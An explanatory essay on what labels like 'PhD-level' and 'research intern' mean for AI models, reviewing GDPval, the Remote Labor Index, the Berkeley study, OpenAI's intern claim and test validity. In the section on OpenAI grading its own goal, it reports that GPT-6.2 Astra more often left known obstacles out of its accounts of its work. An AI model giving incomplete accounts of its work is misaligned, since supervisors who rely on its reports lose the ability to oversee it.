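This informal trial, run by one examiner in his own field, is the closest thing to a test of Scott's forecast about qualifying exams, and the result supports his forecast. A reader pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes them easier to reconcile. Another argued that oral exams work for people because people can't remember a great deal without understanding it, which may not be true of a language model.

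In September 2025, Fortnow did not think that passing made GPT-5 a substitute for a doctoral student, because earning a PhD takes significant original research and he had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question. By the following summer, models had solved open problems in several areas of mathematics, so the second part of his objection is out of date. His definition has held up better, because it describes an ability that an examiner can test in an afternoon without deciding whether the candidate could write a thesis.

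One of Fortnow's readers preferred a stricter definition, under which a PhD-level system is one that can write a PhD thesis under a supervisor's direction. If told to extend a known theorem to a new case, it would ask the questions a bright student might ask and then write a publishable paper. According to Fortnow, GPT-5 fell well short of this. The models of late 2026 have done the mathematical part for some problems, but several mathematicians found their papers unreadable, and a thesis committee could reasonably send them back.

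### A defense for bounded questions

The best defense of the label keeps the limits that OpenAI set in 2024. One version, from another of Fortnow's readers, is that the models have PhD-level ability only over short periods. He found GPT-5 and Claude as insightful as a good PhD student in any 30-minute conversation, but they could not concentrate on one problem for months, learn from it and produce a paper.

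The evidence for that version is now very strong. Models have passed all three expert baselines on GPQA, including the inflated one. More generally, Epoch AI argues that test writers can no longer meet all four conditions of the usual reasoning benchmark at once: the tasks are in plain text, experts can finish them in several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and experts beat the models. Test writers now have to add images, set longer tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or pose problems that experts cannot solve either.

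A person with a well-defined question in physics, chemistry or biology can therefore expect a current model to answer it at least as well as a typical specialist would in 15 minutes. This is a considerable ability, and "PhD-level" is a fair description if the speaker mentions the time limit, which Altman did not. Without it, a listener will naturally assume that the model also has the other abilities a doctorate certifies, especially finding a question worth several years of work and noticing when the work has gone wrong.

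"PhD-level" is also close to the last label available from formal education. People who finish a PhD normally have no more general exams to take, and employers judge new researchers by their work. Describing a level beyond "PhD-level" therefore requires tests based on jobs.

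## Tests on professional work

In September 2025, a month after Sam Altman described GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert in anything, OpenAI published a test that used office work instead of exam questions. Models had to write the kinds of reports, quotes and spreadsheets that professionals produce, and other professionals judged the results. The best model came close to matching people with years of experience. Within a year, two other groups published tests built on larger pieces of work, and the best models failed those most of the time.

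### GDPval and the win-or-tie rate

OpenAI's test GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector they selected the occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out any in which less than 60 percent of the tasks were digital.

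Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished product. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must use a price list to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them, five for each occupation.

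Graders from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked unlabeled products by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought the model's product was at least as good as the professional's.

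A professional compared with an equally skilled professional would score 50 percent on this measure, not 100 percent, if there were no ties, and 60 percent if graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties. In general, if a share t of comparisons are ties, each of two evenly matched sides wins (1 − t)/2 of the time, so its win-or-tie rate is (1 − t)/2 + t, or (1 + t)/2.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent, slightly below equality with the professionals. Because OpenAI designed the test, a competitor's win makes deliberate bias toward OpenAI's models unlikely. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). With that many ties, a model equal to the professionals would have scored 57 percent, so graders clearly preferred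 GPT-5.2 Pro's work. The mid-2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts put GPT-5.4 at about 83 percent.

Graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Later models may also have had an unfair advantage on about 5 percent of the public tasks, which are set in periods that have since passed. For example, one task calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. These weaknesses don't seem large enough to account for a rise from 48 to 83 percent.

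GDPval excludes much of what makes a job hard. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model delivers its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also found that models did worse when the request gave less context.

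### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had released Humanity's Last Exam, published the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

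A model receives the client's brief and the input files. Three people compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the model's product as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which a majority judges the model's product acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system in the first results was Manus, a commercial AI agent (a model with software that lets it carry out a series of actions). It succeeded at six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent, while GPT-5 succeeded at four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total. Their average price was less than half the average for all projects, so Manus had mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the products they analyzed and missing parts in 36 percent. Some failures were obvious, such as an eight-second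 video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because almost every product failed. Two judges who each accepted 3 percent of the products at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). But the researchers also checked every product the judges had passed, and many of the failures were obvious.

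Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5. That figure was based on 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished.

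*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest scores, from November: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The figures come from comparisons that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2, so they deserve more caution than the July results.

Some of the rise reflects better testing. In the first round, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software. The three models in the July round worked under similar conditions, apart from a larger budget for the more expensive Fable 5, but their scores ranged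 from 6 to 16 percent. Most of the recent progress therefore probably comes from better models.

### The Berkeley study

In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* reported that models had scored below 25 percent on job tasks from more than 50 industries. The article described *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, but the main results cover only the roughly 150 public ones.

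A model works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a program checks most of the results. The most common scoring method gives zero to any result that fails an initial test, such as whether the file opens or whether the cutting tool avoids collisions, and scores the rest for quality.

News reports cited the *full-pass rate*, the share of tasks on which a model earned every point. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, 24.0 percent, running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Fable 5 got 22.0 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The table shows GPT-5.5's results under both scoring methods.

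| Difficulty | Tasks | Full-pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Middle | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The average score, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 42 percent. "Below 25 percent" is therefore accurate for finished work, but it would understate how much of the work the model did. The headline's "far from human level" is harder to support, because the main results include no score for people, and a second professional who repeated a colleague's project might also miss points on a strict checklist.

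### Why the scores are so far apart

The same model can score very differently on different tests, so the age of the models does not fully explain the gaps between test results. GPT-5.5 with Codex fully passed 24 percent of the Berkeley tasks but scores 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of about 100 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and, at a different setting, 2.5 percent on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

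APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, is evidence against the most obvious explanation, which is that the harder tests have longer tasks. The table uses figures from Brand and Burnham for February 2026.

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Short text | Office documents | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
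| Material supplied | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Judge | AI model with a list of criteria | Human expert | Human evaluators |
| Best score | 30% | 74% | 4% |

Models did not score highest on the test with the shortest tasks. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on RLI does not fall as tasks take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some illustrations or programs that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. Task length matters in some fields, such as programming, but it cannot explain the gaps between scores on these three tests.

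Models probably score low on APEX-Agents partly because they have to work out which files matter. A banker's folder in that test contains duplicate files, abandoned drafts and documents about other companies. In GDPval, someone has already selected the relevant files. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so the low score doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone.

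Files and tools explain more of the gap between GDPval and RLI. A model that writes well still has to produce a video or a 3D model, and it may lack the right program. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux computers that the testers used, so models had to use free alternatives. In the Berkeley study, a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but the models usually wrote their own scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of one model's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and better control of a mouse would not fix most of these.

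### One catalog under four scoring rules

All-or-nothing scoring lowers results even when a model does most of the work well. *ShellBench* (2026) describes a benchmark with 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. If a model met 99 percent of such criteria and its failures were independent, it would meet all 71 on about half the tasks (0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.49). Strict checks can also reject correct decisions. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a customer-support test in which a model fails if it makes the correct decision but enters a nonstandard value in a form.

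In an invented example, a furniture shop gives a professional and an AI model photographs and a spreadsheet of 40 products, and asks each for a catalog ready to print. The professional's catalog is correct but plain. The model's is better written and better laid out, but two of its 40 prices are wrong. Two of three experts prefer the model's catalog because the prices are quick to fix. Two of three judges say a client would not accept it as finished work. It meets 19 of the 20 items on a checklist, failing only the one for correct prices.

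| Scoring rule | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Win or tie, as in GDPval | Two of three experts prefer the model's catalog | 67% |
| Acceptance by a client, as in RLI | Two of three judges reject it | 0% |
| Average score on the checklist | 19 of 20 items met | 95% |
| Full pass on the checklist | One item missed | 0% |

If the checklist's author had made correct prices a condition for any credit, as the Berkeley team often did with basic requirements, the 95 percent would also drop to zero. The best scoring rule depends on whether the manager checks the catalog before printing it. If so, the model has saved days of work, and a score of zero is misleading. If not, the shop may have to honor two wrong prices, and zero is a better guide than 95 percent.

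Scores depend on the judge as well as the scoring rule. One RLI project called for images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, alongside a crude and misshapen 3D model. A judge who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. This judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the human judges' 6.3 percent. It ranked the models in much the same order as people did, so its scores could track progress, but they were far too high to use as a measure of ability.

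### What counts as professional level

GDPval supports the claim that when an office task is clearly described and all the material is supplied, experts now usually like a leading model's work at least as much as an experienced professional's. It is reasonable to call that work "professional-level", but the label doesn't cover the rest of the professional's job, which includes finding out what the client wants, collecting the material and taking responsibility for mistakes.

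RLI sets a higher standard because the client must be able to use the result as it is. Even at 41 percent, a model would fail about three clients in five, and a freelancer with that record would soon have no work. But few people could do as well across the whole index, because each project's standard comes from a specialist in that kind of work. A sound editor, for example, would probably fail to design an acceptable engagement ring. A model with a low automation rate could therefore have a wider range than any individual freelancer. That range matters little to clients, who can hire a jeweler for the ring and a sound editor for the audio.

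Which model ranks higher also depends on the work test. GPT-5.5 scored two percentage points higher than Fable 5 in the Berkeley study, a difference of about three tasks, but on RLI, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. An employer who knew only that both models were "at professional level" could not tell which to choose.

Brand and Burnham doubt that even perfect scores on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents would mean that models could replace whole professions, because the tasks are self-contained and the model never has to discuss them with anyone. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like a real job by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that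 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65 percent under Epoch AI's marking scheme. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Whether exams would have predicted this

Exam results would have predicted that models would get better at professional work, but not how much of it they could do. Models that do better on exams have generally done better at work too, and OpenAI's successive models improved on GDPval at a roughly steady rate. But OpenAI's o1 outscored people with PhDs on GPQA in 2024, and a year later its more capable successor GPT-5 completed only four of 240 freelance projects. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but three years later the best model passed only 30 percent of APEX-Agents, a third of which is legal work. GPT-6 Astra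 solved nearly every problem on FrontierMath Tier 4, but its reported score on RLI is only 20.8 percent.

Exams also don't test some qualities that clients notice immediately, such as formatting. In the first GDPval results, GPT-5 was among the most accurate models, but it lost to professionals mainly because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI eliminated the squares by telling the model to check its pages as images, which required no additional professional knowledge. The full set of new instructions raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

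GDPval is the most exam-like of the three tests that Brand and Burnham compare, with self-contained questions and mostly text answers, and models score highest on it. Someone who had seen only exam results could have predicted that models would do well on GDPval, but would have greatly overestimated their scores on RLI in 2025. A freelancer who took the first RLI scores as a sign of many safe years would soon have had reason to reconsider, because the best score rose from 2.5 to a reported 41.3 percent in about 13 months.

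## The mid-level engineer and the research intern

Company leaders have also used job titles to forecast what AI will do at work. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, forecast that an AI would be able to work as a mid-level engineer that year. In October, OpenAI set itself the goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. Two of the three dates have passed, and whether those forecasts came true is less clear than one would expect from a job title and a date.

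### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg said on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code, though it would be very expensive to run at first (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He repeated the forecast around Meta's earnings report at the end of the month, this time speaking of "a good mid-level engineer", according to a second Fortune article (2025).

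An AI that can write code is a much smaller achievement than an AI that can do an engineer's job. A mid-level engineer typically takes a loosely described feature, finds out what its users need, builds it with little supervision, and fixes it when it later breaks. Zuckerberg qualified his claim with "effectively" and "sort of", so it is unclear how much of this work he meant to include.

He was roughly right about writing code, though perhaps late. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's models could complete programming tasks that took engineers a little under an hour, by METR's measurements. Newer models could complete tasks that would take more than a working day. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. But a model can write nearly all the code while engineers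 still do much of the work, such as deciding what to build, describing each piece and checking the result.

Zuckerberg's remarks in 2026 count against the larger claim. In May, Meta laid off about 10 percent of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to teams focused on AI, partly to benefit from AI-assisted work. On July 2 he told staff that progress on AI agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen report this in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, citing a recording heard by Reuters. He recalled that when executives began planning the changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code. He expected more significant benefits within three to six months.

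Reuters does not report that he mentioned the 2025 forecast. But if Meta had been able to replace its mid-level engineers with software by the end of 2025, it would hardly have been waiting for agents to improve six months later. So if the forecast meant that AI would do the whole job, it was wrong about Meta.

### OpenAI's definition of an intern

OpenAI chose a more junior title, "research intern", and defined it later. The table shows how descriptions of the intern goal developed, drawing on eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

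| Date | Description of the goal |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "intern-level" AI research assistant |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" research intern that handles tasks a person would need a few days for |
| September 2026 | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The task length stayed the same between March and September, but "under human direction" replaced "autonomous", and the tasks became "well-defined". The March description comes from a press report, so OpenAI may have had these limits in mind from the start, and human interns also work under direction. Even so, a reader who took "autonomous" literally in March would have expected a more independent system than the one OpenAI described in September.

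The September definition also sets no minimum success rate. A system that completes one in ten three-day tasks and a system that completes nine in ten both count as able to carry out "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days", but a laboratory would use them very differently.

### The evidence in OpenAI's post

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". Much of the evidence in the announcement is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. The research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent's running time each) for every workday of human labor.

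eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each uses three agent-workdays, even if all four produce nothing of value. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

OpenAI has other figures that are closer to the definition. It used an AI classifier to sort researchers' requests by the time a person would need and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks in that group alone, whatever their overall success rate. These tasks would also take a person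 at most a day, while the definition refers to a few days.

These interventions do not contradict OpenAI's claim. Interns also ask questions partway through a day's work, and a count of interventions does not distinguish a one-line correction from a complete change of plan. The figure is more useful for judging how far the agents are from the next job title. OpenAI also found that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

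The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's chart. He reads it as showing that agents succeed without help only 86 percent of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts their 80 percent *time horizon*, the length of task they complete alone 80 percent of the time, at roughly 15 minutes. METR had estimated a horizon of three hours, 12 times as long, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own set of programming tasks.

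Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Another difference is that nobody helps a model during a benchmark, whereas a researcher at OpenAI who sees an agent going slightly wrong will step in because that is quicker, even if the agent would have recovered by itself. Naam's 15-minute figure therefore probably underestimates what the agents could do alone. His data also end in July, several weeks before OpenAI's announcement. But the gap is large, and the short tasks are the strongest evidence of it. A researcher can't yet leave a model alone for three days if it needs help or fails on one in seven 15-minute jobs.

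### Agents on unpublished research questions

In the most informative outside test, agents attempted harder work than OpenAI's definition requires. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

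Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and open access to the web. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six. They also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no hints about the questions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who answered the question beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. But the agents' two papers scored only 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

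The logs show that the agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but went wrong by abandoning them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

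The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. The agent working on personas ran stronger experiments that its reviewer had demanded, but neither agent rethought the basis of its data or methods. They responded to the most serious criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

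Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software, produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. But all these models came before GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer ones.

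Hardly any human intern would produce a NeurIPS paper alone in six days either, when the original authors needed months. So the rejections are only weak evidence that the models fell short of OpenAI's research intern, and the successful engineering is mild evidence that they matched it. The rejections are much stronger evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not yet researchers. A researcher has to notice that an approach has failed and decide what to try next, and the agents did this badly even when they were given the criticism.

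### Research "led" by Claude

In its research index, Anthropic rates how much of the work Claude does rather than using job titles. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Naam also reads from Anthropic's graph that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the tasks and completes none of them autonomously.

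An advantage of the index is that it separates help, leadership and full autonomy, which the label "intern" combines. Its main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of tasks that Claude leads can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose Claude leads one of 100 tasks. Staff then start 34 extra small tasks because Claude makes them quick, and Claude leads them all. If the index counts tasks equally, Claude's share rises to 35 of 134, or 26 percent, although it cannot lead anything harder than before.

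METR researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to interviews and to results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI use caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

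The same study shows how unreliable impressions from inside a company can be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor, because some work still has to wait for computing power or a decision.

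People remained in control throughout and used the models mainly as assistants. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A company can thus double its pace without an automated researcher, so someone watching only for AI to reach that level would miss the change.

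Outsiders cannot fully check METR's study either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### A goal graded by its author

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment. This does not make the claim false, and the post was more than an advertisement. OpenAI published the unflattering figure on interventions, and Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the same occasion to warn of growing dangers and call for a slowdown.

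OpenAI might well have announced success even if its system fell somewhat short of a research intern. Suppose a reader starts at 50 percent, and thinks OpenAI would announce success with 95 percent probability if its system matched an intern and 60 percent if it was slightly worse. After the announcement, she should put the probability that the system matches an intern at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 percent. If the system instead passed an outside test that a true match would pass 90 percent of the time and the weaker system 10 percent, her estimate should rise from 50 to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but a vague definition always makes OpenAI more likely to announce success with the weaker system, so the announcement is less informative.

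METR (2026) had already found this kind of weakness in another company's self-assessment. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI assessed its own models again in November and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly deployed model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules. The same document reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That is a serious fault in an intern, because a supervisor who didn't watch the work has to rely on the intern's account of it.

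### What an intern learns

In a research intern's first week, explaining a task and checking the result may take a supervisor longer than doing it. The internship is worthwhile because the intern learns. By the third month she knows which data are unreliable, remembers what went wrong earlier, and needs less direction. She may also point out that the assigned task is the wrong one. By the end, the group knows whether it wants to hire her as a researcher.

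OpenAI's definition covers only the tasks. An agent can keep notes and read a project's files far faster than a person, which is why Amodei thought models might manage without months of experience. But Naam notes that models still struggle to learn reliably from ongoing work, and the agents in the shadow evaluations gained little from 15 rounds of criticism. So an agent may need as much supervision after three months on a project as it did in the first week.

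OpenAI set its researcher goal 18 months after its intern goal. That gap is an estimate of how long it will take to train a better model, and nothing in human careers supports it. The two titles sound like stages of one career because interns often become researchers as they gain experience, but a model does not become a researcher by doing an intern's tasks.

OpenAI describes the researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 falls only three months after Aschenbrenner's window for the same job ends. Dwarkesh Patel has offered a reason to think such dates are realistic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics at which models suddenly became so good, since both reward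 great persistence in working through many fairly easy improvements.

Patel's argument is strong for AI research that aims to raise a number, such as a model's speed or test score. It is weaker for choosing a question or deciding what would answer it, where the shadow evaluations found the worst failures. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies falls into each category. They also point out that AI reviewers that can recognize good research could help train better researchers, much as proof checkers helped in mathematics. Their own reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so the result does not show whether the reviewers recognize quality or reject everything.

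### An independent test

A fair test of the intern claim would compare agents with human interns on the same tasks. An outside group would collect, say, 100 well-defined tasks from unpublished projects, each of which should take a skilled researcher two to four days. It would publish the pass mark before anyone started. Interns and agents would have the same access to a supervisor, and researchers who did not know whether an intern or an agent had produced a result would decide whether it was good enough to use. The group would report every attempt. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a system that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

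The group would also have to record the supervisor's time. If a task would take a researcher T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing and checking it take s hours, the average saving is pT − s. For a 24-hour task that needs six hours of supervision, an agent that succeeds half the time saves six hours on average, and one that succeeds less than a quarter of the time takes up more of the researcher's time than it saves. The formula assumes the supervisor can recognize a failure, which is not always true in research.

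To test learning, the tasks would have to follow one another in the same projects over about three months, so that lessons from early tasks help with later ones. A human intern should need less supervision as the months pass. If the agent needs just as much throughout, it is doing intern-level tasks without the learning that turns an intern into a researcher.

A better test of the March 2028 goal would follow the shadow evaluations, but with dozens of unpublished questions instead of two. Independent experts could grade a mix of the agents' papers and the original authors' papers without knowing which were which. OpenAI could allow this without revealing its methods, because the questions would come from outside the company.

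## Why the same score means different things for people and models

A test that gives an AI agent an intern's tasks measures its ability to do that work directly. An exam is less direct, because an examiner has to infer from a few hours of answers what a candidate could do elsewhere. This inference usually works for students but has often failed for models. Testing specialists have studied such failures for decades, because an exam can also mislead when a new group of people takes it.

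### Validity and invariance

Sühr and colleagues use a strict definition of construct validity with two conditions. The ability a test is supposed to measure must exist, and differences in that ability must cause differences in scores. A spelling test that a teacher reads aloud in a noisy hall partly fails the second condition, because some differences in scores come from where the pupils sat. The first condition can take much longer to check. Psychologists proposed in the 1970s that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and needed decades of experiments to show that the two are separate.

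Measurement invariance also has an exact definition. Write X for the score, ξ for the underlying ability and g for the group. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, if two candidates have the same ability, knowing which group each belongs to does not help anyone predict their scores. Suppose a mathematics question is about the rules of a baseball tournament. An American student and a French student may be equally good at mathematics, but the American is more likely to get the question right. Their marks on it cannot be compared as measures of mathematical ability, though they are a fair record of who solved the problem.

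### Two candidates with 70 marks

A hypothetical exam has 50 questions that require only recall and 50 that require reasoning, each worth one mark. A student gets 35 of each kind right. A model gets 48 of the recall questions and 22 of the reasoning questions right, so both score 70.

An employer wants to know how they would do on a new task with 50 steps, of which 10 require recall and 40 require reasoning. If both keep the success rates they had on the exam, the expected results are:

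- student: 10 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.70 = 35 steps
- model: 10 × 0.96 + 40 × 0.44 = 27.2 steps

The student completes 70 percent of the steps and the model 54 percent. On a task with 40 recall steps and 10 reasoning steps, the student would still complete 70 percent, but the model would complete about 86 percent. The total score of 70 predicts neither of the model's results.

Examiners can usually rely on a single total for students because those who remember a course well also tend to reason well about it. Few students would score 48 for recall and 22 for reasoning, so a total of 70 nearly always means about 35 for each. Examiners don't have the experience with models to assume the same about a model's total.

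Reporting two separate marks would help, but it might not be enough. Suppose that the student has seen none of the questions before, but a fifth of the reasoning questions closely resemble problems in the model's training data. The model solves all of these and 30 percent of the others, which gives the same 44 percent as before (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). If the new task contains no familiar problems, the model would complete an average of only 10 × 0.96 + 40 × 0.30 = 21.6 steps.

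| | Exam total | New task, predicted from the total | Predicted from the two marks | Expected without familiar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 70 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Model | 70 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 27.2 | 21.6 |

The first error comes from combining two abilities into one score when they are correlated in students but not in the model. The second arises because the reasoning questions lack measurement invariance, meaning that the model gets more of them right than a student with the same ability to solve new problems would.

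### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare inferring a human trait from a model's test score to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not indicate death, as it could in a person.

Researchers usually check invariance one question at a time. In the simplest model, the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

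where αᵢ is a starting value, εᵢ is noise and λᵢ is the *factor loading*, which expresses how strongly the answer depends on the trait ξ. If the loadings differ between two groups, the question does not measure the trait equally well in both.

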